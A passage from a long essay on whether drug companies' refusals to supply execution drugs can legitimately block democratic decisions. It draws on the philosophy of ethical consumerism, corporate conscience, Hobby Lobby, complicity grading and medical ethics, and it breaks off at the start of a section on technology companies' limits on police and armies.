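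Death penalty supporters in Nebraska lost in the legislature, took their case to the public and won, which is what Alito had told the penalty's opponents to do. If every drugmaker may then withhold its product, and may also recover whatever the state manages to buy, the law remains in force but officials can never carry it out, and the voters' right to decide on a punishment has no practical effect. Each company can say that it speaks only for itself and that the state is free to buy elsewhere, but the state has nowhere else to buy once every company refuses.

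The argument shows that many separate refusals can together amount to a veto. It gives judges a strong reason to be cautious about extending a manufacturer's control over drugs a state has bought honestly. But it does not establish that any particular company must supply drugs for an execution, or that a state may deceive a seller when it cannot find a willing one.

It also matters whether the state has other options. Nebraska relied on a purchase from a supplier it refused to name, but its legislators could have considered another method of execution. Utah had already made the firing squad a backup, and Oklahoma had turned to nitrogen. Nebraska's legislators could also have paid for the state to make its own drugs, or proposed a law requiring companies to supply them and defended it in court. Any of these might have been expensive, unpopular or unlawful, but legislators would have had to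 argue for it in public, and voters could have held them responsible for the means as well as the punishment.

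## Whether market pressure may block a public decision: the debate since 2012

When Judge Kopf weighed a drug company's interest against a referendum, philosophers had been debating a similar conflict for six years, in which critics accused shoppers of bypassing democracy. The debate began with Waheed Hussain's *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012). Hussain asked whether people may use their power as customers to change how others behave when voters and legislators could decide the matter instead.

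### Private purchases as lawmaking

Hussain's argument covers only people who buy something, or refuse to, partly to give someone else an economic reason to change. Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, give the examples of a person who buys fair-trade coffee so that manufacturers will treat growers better, and one who boycotts pharmacies for selling the morning-after pill. The argument does not apply to people who avoid a product only because they don't want to be complicit in wrongdoing.

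Hussain thinks a successful boycott can bring about a better policy in an objectionable way, as a rich person might by bribing politicians to spend more on healthcare for the poor. The law creates and protects the power to buy and sell, so society may limit what people use that power for, just as it gives citizens a vote but forbids them to sell it.

Hassoun, in *Consumption and Social Change*, sets out the values that Hussain thinks unrestricted market pressure threatens. Such pressure can take away people's basic liberties, as when customers boycott a religious minority. It gives the rich and well organised more influence than other citizens, and it replaces argument with bargaining. Those who apply it rely on the state to enforce property rights while imposing rules that no legislature has had to justify. The pressure also brings political quarrels into everyday trade, where people who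 disagree about politics need to cooperate.

In *倫理的消費はリベラル・デモクラシーの脅威か*, a Japanese article on whether ethical consumption threatens liberal democracy, Matsuo (2023) recounts one of Hussain's examples of unequal power. After Mexico voted in 1975 for a United Nations resolution that called Zionism a form of racism, American Jews boycotted the country as a holiday destination. Palestinians had too little economic power to put similar pressure on a foreign government.

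Hussain does not conclude that people must never use market pressure. They may use it as an "informal prologue to formal democratic lawmaking", which means acting rather like a committee that drafts a rule for other citizens to consider. Fink and Schubert quote the six conditions that such a campaign has to meet:

1. It deprives nobody of their basic liberties.
2. It aims at the common good, on some reasonable understanding of what that is.
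3. Lawmakers or voters have not already addressed the issue through formal democratic procedures.
4. The process that directs the pressure is suitably representative and deliberative.
5. That process produces standards and arguments on which legislators could base a law.
6. The campaign aims to raise awareness and, if necessary, to put the issue on the legislative agenda.

Hussain argues that once the formal process has settled an issue, people may not use their bargaining power to overturn the legislature's decision, even a mistaken one. Opponents of nuclear power might be right about its dangers, but that would not entitle them to stop it by making it too expensive to develop.

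Hussain makes an exception for injustice as severe as apartheid, where the formal process no longer deserves special respect. Polaroid's workers therefore wouldn't have had to meet the six conditions. For pressure across borders, the rule is that campaigners must respect the other country's democratic institutions. As Hassoun explains, British consumers could refuse goods from a company that broke Philippine or international labour standards, but could not insist that it meet British ones.

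### The defence of market pressure

The fullest reply is Kate MacDonald and Christian Barry's *Ethical Consumerism* (2018), which defends what they are willing to call market vigilantism. According to Matsuo, they think Hussain idealises politics. Companies lobby, donate and advertise, so the formal process is already unequal, and consumers who organise a boycott are often trying to counter that corporate power. MacDonald and Barry also reject the comparison with bribery, because a boycott, unlike a bribe, does not corrupt the political process directly.

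They argue that a boycott asking a company to pay more than the minimum wage does not overturn the minimum-wage law, because the law only sets a floor. They also doubt that anyone can say when a legislature has "addressed" an issue, since legislatures return to difficult questions repeatedly. They do accept that boycotters should question their own beliefs, look for further information, and consider how much power they have over the people they want to influence.

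Other critics object to the importance Hussain gives to legislation. Matsuo takes an example from the philosopher Brian Berkey, in which campaigners want a company to drop its sexist advertisements but oppose a legal ban because it would restrict free speech. Hussain's conditions seem to require them to work toward a law they think would be wrong.

These replies help a drugmaker more than they help a campaign against executions. No statute requires Pfizer to supply prisons, so it complies fully with the law when it declines. But a campaign to prevent Nebraska from executing anyone is trying to stop something that Nebraska's law provides for, rather than asking the state to go beyond a legal minimum.

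The argument about countering corporate power is also harder to apply when corporations are the ones refusing. Lechterman, Jenkins and Strawser, in *#StopHateForProfit and the Ethics of Boycotting by Corporations*, consider the more than 1,000 companies that withdrew advertising from social media platforms, especially Facebook, in July 2020. They think a corporation may sometimes have a duty to join a boycott, but warn that its concentrated power can crowd out deliberation and equal participation. Weaver, in *Is Consumer Activism Economic Democracy?*, argues more hopefully that organised buyers, such as those who took part in the United Farm Workers' grape boycotts, can bring economic power under democratic control. But a company's board does not become democratically accountable just because its members agree with the protesters.

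Hassoun rejects both Hussain's conditions and the view that people may promote whatever they believe to be good. Hassoun argues that people may buy as they like within the rules when institutions are just. If institutions are unjust, people may pursue change without a democratic process, provided that they stay within moral limits and the change really is for the better.

Hassoun's test case is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives logging companies a say in its decisions. On Hussain's view, it deserves praise for including them. Critics say it certifies companies that log old-growth forests. If the critics are right, Hassoun would let consumers support a less inclusive scheme that protected forests better.

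On forests, Hassoun can aim for a fairly measurable result. On executions, people disagree about whether having fewer would be an improvement. Hassoun can correctly reply that popular support does not make a wrong acceptable, but each side in Nebraska could say the same about the other's position.

Fink and Schubert object to a different part of the theory, Hussain's exemption from the six conditions for people who shop for price and quality. Hussain exempts them because markets need such choices to make people better off. Fink and Schubert point out that, under this exemption, a boycotter who violates other people's rights could escape criticism by buying exactly the same things for entirely selfish reasons. They add that bargain hunting also changes society, and that one shopper's boycott may change nothing. They argue that, by Hussain's own reasoning, a purchase's effects should matter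 more than the buyer's motive.

Their objection is even stronger when applied to suppliers. Fresenius Kabi kept propofol away from American prisons largely to protect its business. A rule based on motives would place fewer demands on it than on a company with a moral objection to executions, although Missouri would lose the drug either way.

### Boycotts as enforcement

A boycott can also resemble punishment more than lawmaking. Radzik's *Boycotts and the social enforcement of justice* examines boycotts as a way for private citizens to respond together to wrongdoing. In Radzik's view, the justification for a boycott depends on what the boycotters are doing as well as on whether their moral criticism is reasonable. Someone who stops dealing with a wrongdoer to avoid complicity needs a different justification from someone who wants to make the wrongdoer suffer.

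An obvious weakness of private enforcement is that its targets get no trial. Chris MacDonald (2026), in *Vigilantism and the Rule of Law*, compares vigilantes with police and courts, which must follow rules about evidence, witnesses and the standard of proof. Vigilantes usually act without these safeguards, and may not know why they matter. In 2020, for example, Twitter users relying on a blurry photograph wrongly identified a man in Bethesda, Maryland, as the cyclist who had attacked people in a park, and he received threats.

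Boycotters make similar mistakes. Lechterman and colleagues describe a 2018 boycott of Chinook salmon in Seattle meant to protect the food supply of endangered orcas. Experts said regulators were already keeping the catch sustainable, so the boycott hurt local fishing crews and did nothing for the orcas.

This kind of error is less likely with executions, because states announce them in advance and don't deny carrying them out. The risk is greater when the state keeps a supplier's name secret, since campaigners may have to guess which pharmacy sold the drug.

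Chris MacDonald confines the analysis to vigilantes who use violence, and remarks that if ethical consumerism counts as vigilantism, the concept is very broad. The word "vigilante" fits the drugmakers especially badly. A typical vigilante breaks the law to enforce it, whereas the drugmakers broke no law and objected to lawful executions. They applied a stricter standard than the law's, so Hussain's comparison with lawmaking is more apt than a comparison with policing.

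### Hussain's conditions and the execution drugs

Hussain wrote the conditions for consumers, but they also show which parts of the execution-drug refusals are open to a democratic objection. The refusals did not take away anyone's basic liberties. The companies wanted doctors and hospitals to keep getting the drugs, and a prison system has no freedom of speech or religion. Prisoners did suffer when states switched to worse drugs, but the states chose to switch.

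The refusers' aims also qualify as reasonable conceptions of the common good. Abolishing the death penalty, reserving medicines for healing and protecting the supply of propofol are all aims a citizen could defend to others in good faith, but so is executing murderers. This condition excludes grudges and pure self-interest, but it can't be used to choose between serious moral positions.

The refusals are much harder to defend on issues that the formal process has already addressed. States that execute people have passed laws authorizing the punishment and usually the method. They have therefore decided that executions should happen, and Nebraska's voters decided this directly, but no state appears to have passed a law requiring private companies to supply the drugs. Whether the relevant issue is execution itself or the supply of drugs depends on what the refuser is trying to achieve. Reprieve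 wanted to end executions, while Lundbeck wanted to keep its epilepsy drug from being used in them.

MacDonald and Barry's doubt about when an issue is settled has some force here. Nebraska's legislature abolished the death penalty in 2015, and its voters restored it in 2016. A company that refused to sell execution drugs in the summer of 2015 would have had the legislature on its side, but two years later the same policy would have put it at odds with the voters. Still, a recent referendum settles an issue about as firmly as democratic politics can, so the 2016 vote seems to count as addressing the death penalty if anything does.

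The process behind the refusals was neither representative nor very deliberative. Campaigners, investors and company boards made the decisions, and most voters in Texas or Missouri had no part in them. Lundbeck came closest to deliberating, since it consulted widely outside the company before acting. New York's pension fund, which pressed Pfizer, is a public body, but it belongs to a state without the death penalty.

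The companies did better at producing standards that a legislature could adopt. A state could enact Pfizer's certification rule for government buyers almost unchanged. The European Union had already adopted an export rule based on some of the campaigners' arguments.

Campaigners raised awareness and openly wanted abolition of the death penalty. Most of the companies were not trying to change the law. Legislatures took up the subject after the shortages began, but often to hide suppliers' names or authorise other methods of execution.

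A campaign to end executions by cutting off the drugs therefore fails Hussain's test, mainly because it tries to defeat a decision made through the formal process. Opponents of the death penalty might appeal to the exception for grave injustice, but their case differs from apartheid, which denied most South Africans the vote. Nebraskans on both sides could campaign and vote in 2016. If strong moral objections were enough for the exception to apply, it would cover almost every law that people actively oppose.

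Hussain's rule about pressure across borders also counts against the European campaigners, who used market pressure to change what American states did. Gibson and Lain argue that the market has replaced formal law as the main way international norms limit American executions. The rule is harder to apply to European governments, because Italian officials answer to Italian voters for exports from a factory near Milan, even if they are also trying to influence Texas.

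### Declining to take part and punishing someone else

A company that only wants to stay out of executions resembles the consumer with clean hands, whom Hussain does not criticise. In a typical boycott, customers withhold their money until the target changes its behaviour towards a third party, and the money may have little to do with that behaviour. A drugmaker that declines to supply an execution withholds the drug that would kill the prisoner, and can stay out of the execution without changing anyone's mind.

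One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the refuser would still achieve its aim if the government found another seller. A company that wanted only to keep out of executions would, but a campaigner who wanted to stop them would not. Another way is to look at how much the refuser withholds. Pfizer still sold its restricted drugs to public hospitals. If it had refused to sell a state any vaccines until the legislature abolished the death penalty, it would have been punishing patients to put pressure on lawmakers, much as Barrett cut off police forces over a gun law.

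Declining and coercing are harder to tell apart in practice, because several parties often applied pressure at once. The investment firm that sold its Mylan shares may have wanted only to drop an embarrassing holding, but other drugmakers could take the sale as a warning. A German official told Missouri's governor that using propofol in executions would probably lead to export controls, which meant hospitals could lose the drug because of what prisons did. The pressure was coercive even if the warning was accurate and well meant.

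Pressure on a supplier can also wrong the supplier. Altman (2021), in *Are Boycotts, Shunning, and Shaming Corrupt?*, argues that these tactics can give people a corrupt incentive to abandon aims that are central to their lives. The targets want to keep money and social pressure out of their most important decisions, and a boycott leads them to participate willingly in defeating that ambition. The objection hardly applies to Pfizer, which has no personal concern with authenticity. It does apply to a pharmacist who sincerely believes that helping the state carry out a jury's sentence is a public duty, and who stops because a campaign is driving customers away. Anyone who defends a drugmaker's right to refuse on principle should be uneasy about pressuring the pharmacist to act against principle.

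### Why the number of suppliers matters

A company that only wants to avoid taking part can still block a public decision if nobody else makes the product. That power shrinks quickly as the number of suppliers grows, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the lakeside town wants its goose bait, and each company that makes it has a one-half chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The town needs only one willing seller, so the companies block the cull only if they all refuse. With *n* companies, the chance of that is (1/2)ⁿ.

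| Number of suppliers | Chance that all of them refuse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | about 3% |
| 10 | about 0.1% |

The council has an even chance of being able to carry out its vote if there is one supplier, but will find a seller about 97 times in 100 if there are five. With five suppliers, each company can therefore follow its conscience without much effect on the cull.

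The calculation depends on the companies deciding independently. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that either an animal-welfare campaign persuades every maker to refuse or a foreign government bans exports of the bait. If neither happens, each company has an even chance of refusing, as before. With n suppliers, the chance that the town gets no bait is 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/2)ⁿ. For five suppliers, it rises from about 3 per cent to about 32 per cent. Adding more suppliers barely helps, because they cannot reduce the 30 per cent chance of a shared cause cutting off all supply.

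The drugmakers' record looks much more like this second version. By 2016, all 25 manufacturers with federal approval to make potential execution drugs had declared that they opposed that use. If each company had independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of all 25 refusing would have been about one in 33 million. For the chance of all 25 refusing to reach 50 per cent, each company would have needed a 97 per cent probability of refusing.

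Reprieve's campaign, pressure from investors and the European controls explain part of this agreement. But companies can also agree without anyone coordinating them. Drugmakers are all in the business of healing people, and most sell too little to prisons to miss the income. Unanimity alone therefore does not prove a conspiracy.

The model leaves out much. Real companies respond to money, and Arizona found a willing seller by paying far more than before. A declared policy doesn't always keep the drug out of prisons. A single willing seller may also have too little to sell, or may change its mind.

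To judge how much power its refusal carries, a supplier must also count the adequate substitutes for its product, including those made by companies likely to refuse for the same reason. Thiopental had a single American maker, but a prison that would accept another anaesthetic had more sellers to approach.

### Suppliers that answer to no voters

Voters can't remove Pfizer's directors the way they can remove a governor who carries out too many executions or too few. This objection applies whether or not Pfizer's refusal to supply drugs for executions is right, just as Hussain's briber does wrong even when the money improves healthcare.

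Defenders of a refusal can reply that Pfizer's terms are not a law, because they bind only those who buy its products and not everyone in the state. The death penalty remains legal, and any other company may sell the state what Pfizer won't. Unlike a coffee company facing a boycott, which can't make its customers come back, a legislature can try to overrule a supplier by passing a law.

The strength of this reply depends on the number of independent alternatives. If the town has only one bait maker, a refusal leaves the law in place, but the council must spend time and money to regain something residents have already approved. A refusal can have that effect even if the company wants to stay out of politics.

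Some of that burden is a normal part of democracy, though. Voting for a policy has never guaranteed that particular people will agree to carry it out. Governments have to recruit executioners and doctors as well as buy drugs, and they may find that citizens who support a punishment do not want to administer it. If many suppliers refuse independently, voters learn something about their policy that they could not learn from a referendum. They learn much less if one campaign or one foreign ministry caused all the refusals, and they have a better reason to complain that someone else has decided for them.

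Suppliers can make their power somewhat more accountable without putting their decisions to a vote. Matsuo would ask boycotters to publish their aims and evidence, keep the harm they cause proportionate, and take reasonable care not to hurt people who did nothing wrong. Lechterman and colleagues add that a boycott should come with public demands and a clear way to end it. Pfizer's announcement did fairly well by these standards, since it named the seven products and explained the restriction, and the company kept the drugs available to patients. Officials in Texas could read the announcement, dispute it and look for another seller, though they had no vote on the restriction.

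## The dispute over corporate conscience, from 2013

A company that withholds a product because it thinks the government's use is wrong is appealing to conscience, and many people doubt that companies have one. The question became a public dispute in 2013, when the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about Hobby Lobby, a craft store chain whose owners objected on religious grounds to a federal health insurance rule. That December, the law professor Mary Ann Glendon wrote in the Boston Globe that businesses "must have the freedom to follow their consciences" if people want them to act responsibly. Nelson (2018) quotes that line and argues against it in *The Trouble with Corporate Conscience*.

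Defenders of corporate conscience attribute moral convictions to the company itself, but ordinary language does not clearly separate a company from its people. Toropin and O'Brien (2026) reported Amodei's rejection of the Pentagon's terms in *Dario Amodei says he 'cannot in good conscience' bow to Pentagon's demands*. They attributed the conscience to him in the headline and to Anthropic in the opening sentence.

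### Can a company hold convictions?

Peter French gave the best-known argument that a company can be a moral agent in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). Every company has an organisation chart and rules about which decisions count as its own. A purchase may need three signatures, and each person may sign for a private reason, such as pleasing a superior. The company's reason comes from its policies and may match none of theirs. French concluded that companies have intentions and can answer for what they do.

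Christian List and Philip Pettit add in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group's position can differ even from what most of its members think. Suppose the company that makes the goose bait has three directors. Its policy is to refuse a sale if the bait would make the birds suffer badly and selling such a bait is wrong. Ann accepts both points, so she would refuse. Ben thinks the birds would suffer but sees nothing wrong with selling, so he would sell. Carla thinks it would be wrong to sell a bait that caused suffering but doubts that this one does, so she would sell too. Yet if the board votes on each point separately, both pass two to one, and the policy commits the company to refusing a sale that most of its directors would make.

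Companies can also build moral checks into their routines. Course notes titled *Kenneth Goodpaster and John Matthews*, after two early defenders of corporate conscience, list ethics officers and environmental audits as examples. The resulting commitments can be stable and expensive. Hobby Lobby closes its shops on Sundays, although its owners calculate that this costs millions of dollars in sales a year.

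Critics reply that having a decision procedure does not give a company a conscience. In *Why Corporations Are Not Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983), Manuel Velasquez denied that companies are moral agents and worried that people who think too highly of companies would sacrifice their own interests to them. *Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs* (Sepinwall, 2015) discusses another objection, based on the work of the philosopher Joel Feinberg, that a company has no interests that anyone should protect for its own sake because it is not conscious.

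The usual reason for respecting conscience, as *Conscientious Objections* (Clipsham 2019) describes it, is the harm people suffer when others require them to violate their own moral integrity. A pharmacist who mixes a lethal dose against her convictions may regret it for the rest of her life. This reasoning poses a serious problem for claims of corporate conscience, because a company can't feel regret and its next board can reverse its convictions by majority vote.

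French and his critics may both be largely right. A company's procedures can make its commitments steady enough that it deserves blame for breaking them, without giving it anything that being compelled to act would harm. Thomas Donaldson took roughly this position in the early 1980s. He called companies moral agents but not moral persons, so they have duties but lack many of the rights people have. Sepinwall shares his aim but argues that existing versions of the strategy fail. Under one leading theory of rights, for example, anything that can make the choices moral agency requires can also hold rights.

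Dow's critics face a similar difficulty. If the company itself did wrong by making napalm, it had a moral reason to stop, so it would be odd to blame Dow while denying that it could have refused on moral grounds.

### Protecting the people in the company

A more modest view is that a company's refusal protects the people who own it or work in it. This is plausible for a family firm, since forcing the firm to sell its products comes close to forcing the family to sell them. But Sepinwall (2014), in *Corporate Piety and Impropriety*, questions whether owners can have the law treat their convictions as the company's while the company still shields them from liability for its wrongs.

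The view is harder to apply to a company with millions of shareholders. Nelson considers whether its conscience could come from the shareholders, the managers or society as a whole. Many shareholders care about more than money, but they have no practical way to turn their scattered values into company policy. Managers can act on their own convictions, but most investors are saving for retirement or their children's education, and did not invest to keep a manager's conscience clear. Nelson argues that managers who aimed directly at the good of society would weaken the competition that makes prices useful. *After Smith Falls*, in the South Carolina Law Review, adds that boards normally run companies without the consent of shareholders or employees, so a board that adopts a religious position imposes it on both.

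These objections are strongest against managers who spend a lot of other people's money on their own principles. They are weaker against Pfizer, which gave up very little by refusing to sell to prisons and had investors asking it to refuse. Employees may also object to how a product is used. A company can often accommodate one objector by giving that person other work, but if most of the people who make the product object, refusing the sale may be the only way to accommodate them.

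Even if companies have no conscience, American law lets them decline most business without giving a reason, and the people who run them still have to consider whether a sale would contribute to a wrong. But the companies would lose a claim to special respect. People who respect a conscientious objector accommodate a conviction they think is mistaken because of what compulsion would do to the objector. A company without a conscience would have to persuade others that the use is wrong, or that its refusal does little harm.

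### What *Hobby Lobby* protected

The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 bars the federal government from substantially burdening a person's exercise of religion unless the burden serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way to serve it. Federal regulations required many employers' health plans to cover 20 methods of contraception at no charge. The Green family, which owns Hobby Lobby, believed that four of these could destroy an embryo and that paying for them would make the family complicit. Leaving them out of the plan would have cost the company about $475 million a year.

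The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company, five to four, in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores, Inc.* (2014). Justice Alito, who wrote the *Glossip* opinion a year later, reasoned that "person" in a federal statute normally includes corporations. He took the modest view of corporate conscience, calling corporate personhood a fiction whose purpose "is to provide protection for human beings", without claiming that a company prays or worships.

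The government argued that the Greens were too remote from any wrong, because an employee would decide whether to use the contraceptives. Alito replied that judges may ask whether a religious belief about complicity is honest, but not whether it is reasonable. He relied on the case of a Jehovah's Witness who was willing to make sheet steel that might end up in weapons, but not to make tank turrets. The Court had refused to call that distinction unreasonable. Alito then assumed that free contraception was a compelling interest and ruled against the government because it had a less restrictive option. The government already let religious nonprofits opt out while their insurers paid for the contraceptives.

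*Hobby Lobby* does not give companies a general right to refuse government business on secular moral grounds. The Act protects the exercise of religion, which does not include a drugmaker's secular belief that medicines are for healing. In 2012 the Senate rejected an amendment that would have let employers refuse health coverage because of "religious beliefs or moral convictions". In 2017, however, federal agencies exempted some businesses with moral objections from the contraception rule, as Nelson notes. Governments can therefore choose to protect secular objections.

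The Court also limited its ruling to closely held companies, each owned by a single family. It thought the unrelated shareholders of a large public company were unlikely to agree to run it under one set of religious beliefs. The Act does not bind the states, which carry out most executions.

Most importantly, the Greens wanted to be excused from a legal duty that came with heavy penalties. A company that declines to sell to a prison or an army usually has no legal duty to sell, so it needs no exemption. If Congress ordered drugmakers to supply federal executions, a religious family that owned a drugmaker could invoke the Act, but Pfizer would have little hope of doing so. This difference is hard to justify morally because a secular objection to killing can be as deeply held as a religious one.

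In *Conscience and Complicity*, Sepinwall (2015) calls the dispute about corporate religious rights a "red herring". The harder question is how far anyone may refuse to contribute to what others do, and it would arise even if every employer were an individual.

### Grading complicity

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer a detailed answer in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They treat complicity as a matter of degree, and they count potential contributions to someone else's wrong as well as actual ones. Joseph Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for how much blame a contributor deserves:

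blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing and knew the act was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but scores zero for responsibility, so deserves no blame. Badness measures how bad the main wrong is. Contribution depends on how essential the help was, how close it was to the wrong in the causal chain, and whether the contributor could have reversed it. Shared purpose measures how far the contributor wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

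Suppose a manufacturer makes pentobarbital powder for medical use. A wholesaler sells some of it to a pharmacy that it suspects of supplying the state prison. The pharmacy uses the powder to prepare a dose to execute a named prisoner. Assume that the execution is wrong, with a badness of 1, and that all three companies only want to be paid, so shared purpose is 0. The other scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

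| Supplier | Responsibility | Contribution | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, unaware of the use | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Manufacturer, after learning of it | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Wholesaler | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Pharmacy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The pharmacy deserves the most blame because it knows whom the dose is for and prepares it just before the state uses it. The manufacturer's score rises ninefold once someone tells it about the execution, although nothing at the factory has changed. Lundbeck was in this position once reporters told it about Oklahoma, and it had to either reduce its contribution or accept more of the blame.

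The contribution score is lower for a supplier that is easier to replace. If several other pharmacies would mix the dose, this pharmacy's contribution might fall from 0.8 to 0.5. If the manufacturer is the only source of the powder, its contribution might rise from 0.3 to 0.7, which would raise its blame to 0.63.

Someone who thinks the execution is just will set badness at zero, which makes all four scores in the table zero. The formula therefore cannot settle a dispute between a drugmaker and a state that disagree about the death penalty. A pharmacist who wants to see a just sentence carried out would also still get a positive score for shared purpose from the second half of the formula, which makes sense only if the purpose is itself wrongful.

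The grading does help to compare complaints. Sepinwall argues that the complicity claims in *Hobby Lobby* went far beyond what legal doctrine or moral theory recognises, because the employers only subsidised insurance that an employee might use. A pharmacy that mixes a dose for a particular execution is much closer to the act it objects to. Yet the Act protected the Greens despite their remote connection and would not protect a pharmacy with a secular objection.

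### Can a company borrow a profession's ethics?

Doctors had rejected a role in executions long before drugmakers did. *Physician Participation in Executions, the Morality of Capital Punishment* (Litton, 2013) lists the American Medical Association, the American Nurses Association and the American Society of Anesthesiologists among the bodies that condemn participation. The medical association's ban covers prescribing the drugs, choosing injection sites, inserting the line and monitoring the prisoner's vital signs. The association treats a doctor's opinion of capital punishment as a personal matter but holds that a member of a profession dedicated to preserving life should not take part in executions. Some doctors take part anyway, and many states protect them from discipline by medical boards.

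On 30 March 2015 the American Pharmacists Association took a similar position, announcing in *APhA House of Delegates Adopts Policy Discouraging Pharmacist Participation in Execution* (2015) that taking part was "fundamentally contrary to the role of pharmacists as providers of health care". Watson (2015) noted in *Pharmacists' group discourages providing execution drugs* that the association has no legal power to stop its members from selling execution drugs. The association also has an older policy of opposing laws that require or forbid pharmacists to participate. In June ASHP (2015), which represents hospital pharmacists, also declared its opposition to pharmacists' participation in executions.

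The pharmacists were partly reacting to the drugmakers. William Fassett, who drafted the March policy, said it became necessary only because manufacturers' refusals had led states to seek execution drugs from pharmacies, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *American Pharmacists Association Assisting Executions Fundamentally Contrary to the Role of Pharmacists*.

Compounding pharmacists, who were receiving the states' orders, had more mixed feelings. Their association, then called the International Academy of Compounding Pharmacists, issued a statement that is preserved in the Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding's *APC Position on Compounding of Lethal Injection Drugs* (2015). It discouraged members from preparing execution drugs but recognised each pharmacist's right to decide according to "personal, ethical and religious beliefs". The association blamed the situation on manufacturers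 that had "unilaterally decided" to stop selling, and called for a national discussion of whether a manufacturer may restrict an approved drug to uses that fit its "corporate values". The compounders thus accepted that an individual could refuse on grounds of conscience but questioned whether a company could. They also had an interest in complaining, because the manufacturers' refusals had brought them unwanted customers.

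A pharmacy that pharmacists own and run can easily adopt their professional ethics. Pfizer has a weaker claim to those ethics, because it has taken no oath and has no patients. But it makes products for doctors to use in treatment, and its business depends on their trust, so it can reasonably refuse to supply its products for a use that the medical profession considers a misuse of medicine. A company selling nitrogen to welders and food packers would need a different reason to refuse.

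The government also benefits when a supplier relies on a profession's ethics, because officials can predict what a professional rule will forbid much better than they can predict a chief executive's convictions. The rule is public, usually older than the dispute, and written by many people who had no part in the sale.

Litton doubts, however, that professional ethics can avoid the argument about the death penalty. Carlo Musso, a doctor who opposes capital punishment, has taken part in executions to reduce the prisoner's suffering, and regards refusing as abandoning a dying patient. Litton argues that if justice required the death penalty, the case against doctors' participation would be much weaker. That seems right, because although the rule that medicine is for healing gives a doctor or a drugmaker some reason to stay out of executions, the strength of that reason depends partly on how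 wrong executions are.

### Reputation, selectivity and replacement

Sceptics often say that a company claiming a moral objection is really protecting its reputation. Drugmakers cited both motives in their statements, and Fresenius Kabi argued in court mainly from its business interests. The motive matters when a company asks to be excused from a law. Alito noted in *Hobby Lobby* that a company inventing a religious belief to save money would lose its case. The motive matters much less when a company has no legal duty to sell, because a company that refuses for a selfish reason still avoids contributing to a wrong.

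A company that wants credit for its conscience should be able to show that it has given something up for its convictions. The Greens gave up Sunday sales, but Hospira gave up much less by objecting to executions, since thiopental brought in so little of its revenue.

Another common complaint is that the objection is selective. An article in Small Wars Journal, for example, calls Anthropic's limits on autonomous targeting and domestic spying "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". A company can object to one use and accept another without hypocrisy, just as the Jehovah's Witness was willing to make steel but not turrets. The Greens likewise objected to only four of the 20 contraceptives. Complicity comes in degrees, so anyone who takes it seriously has to draw a line somewhere, and opponents will find its position arbitrary.

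Selectivity does more damage to a company's claim of conscience if the company cannot explain it. A drugmaker that kept its product out of Texas prisons but knowingly sold it for executions in another country would need to explain why it treated the two differently. If the only difference were American press coverage of Texas, critics could fairly conclude that the company objected to the publicity.

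The replacement objection is that refusing achieves nothing because someone else will supply the product anyway. Bernard Williams discussed a similar problem in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can get a job developing them. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because people are specially responsible for what they themselves do. He argued that a theory that ignores this cannot make sense of their integrity.

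That reply is weaker for a company if only people have integrity to lose. The company's defenders can argue from causation instead. Katz, writing about consumers in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, explains why it is hard to call a person complicit when their single purchase makes no difference to what a company does. A supplier's contribution is easier to identify. If its vial killed the prisoner, the supplier helped to kill him, even though another vial was available. On Lepora and Goodin's grading, an available replacement reduces the supplier's blame but does not eliminate it.

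Complicity and legitimacy also conflict when a supplier is hard to replace. The only maker of a product contributes more by selling it than a supplier with many rivals would, so it has a stronger moral reason to refuse. But its refusal also does the most to block a public decision, so it cannot answer the charge that refusing is illegitimate just by showing that selling would make it deeply complicit.

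### Burdens on other people

Douglas NeJaime and Reva Siegel (2015), in *Conscience Wars*, warn that complicity claims can burden third parties in a way that many older conscience claims did not. A worker who won't work on the Sabbath asks to be excused from their own duties, whereas a complicity claim concerns what other people do, often lawfully. Exempting the objector may deprive those people of something they are entitled to, and may also stigmatise them as wrongdoers.

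The justices in *Hobby Lobby* disagreed about this risk. Alito wrote that the effect on the company's female employees would be "precisely zero", because insurers could pay for the contraceptives instead. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the majority had put the owners' beliefs ahead of thousands of women who did not share them. Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the majority but wrote that one person's religious exercise must not "unduly restrict other persons, such as employees, in protecting their own interests".

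Refusing to supply execution drugs can endanger people, including hospital patients and the condemned prisoners, who may be executed with a worse drug. The danger grows as more companies along the supply chain refuse on grounds of complicity, because those furthest from the execution often handle many other goods that people need. A courier that refused every parcel for a prison because one might contain pentobarbital would avoid a very small share of the blame, and could leave diabetic inmates without insulin.

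## Technology companies' limits on police and armies, 2016 to 2025

Technology companies can often alter or withdraw a product long after selling it, whereas a drug company that has shipped a vial can only enforce its contracts or sue. An iPhone accepts a new operating system only if Apple has signed it, and satellite internet works only while its operator keeps it on. This control makes use restrictions easier to enforce, but it leaves customers more vulnerable if the company changes its mind.

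### Apple and the locked iPhone

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and later died in a shootout with police. The FBI recovered Farook's iPhone but could not unlock it. On 16 February 2016 a federal judge ordered Apple to help, according to The Arlington Cardinal's *Apple Writes Open Letter to Customers About Encryption, iPhone and Security*.

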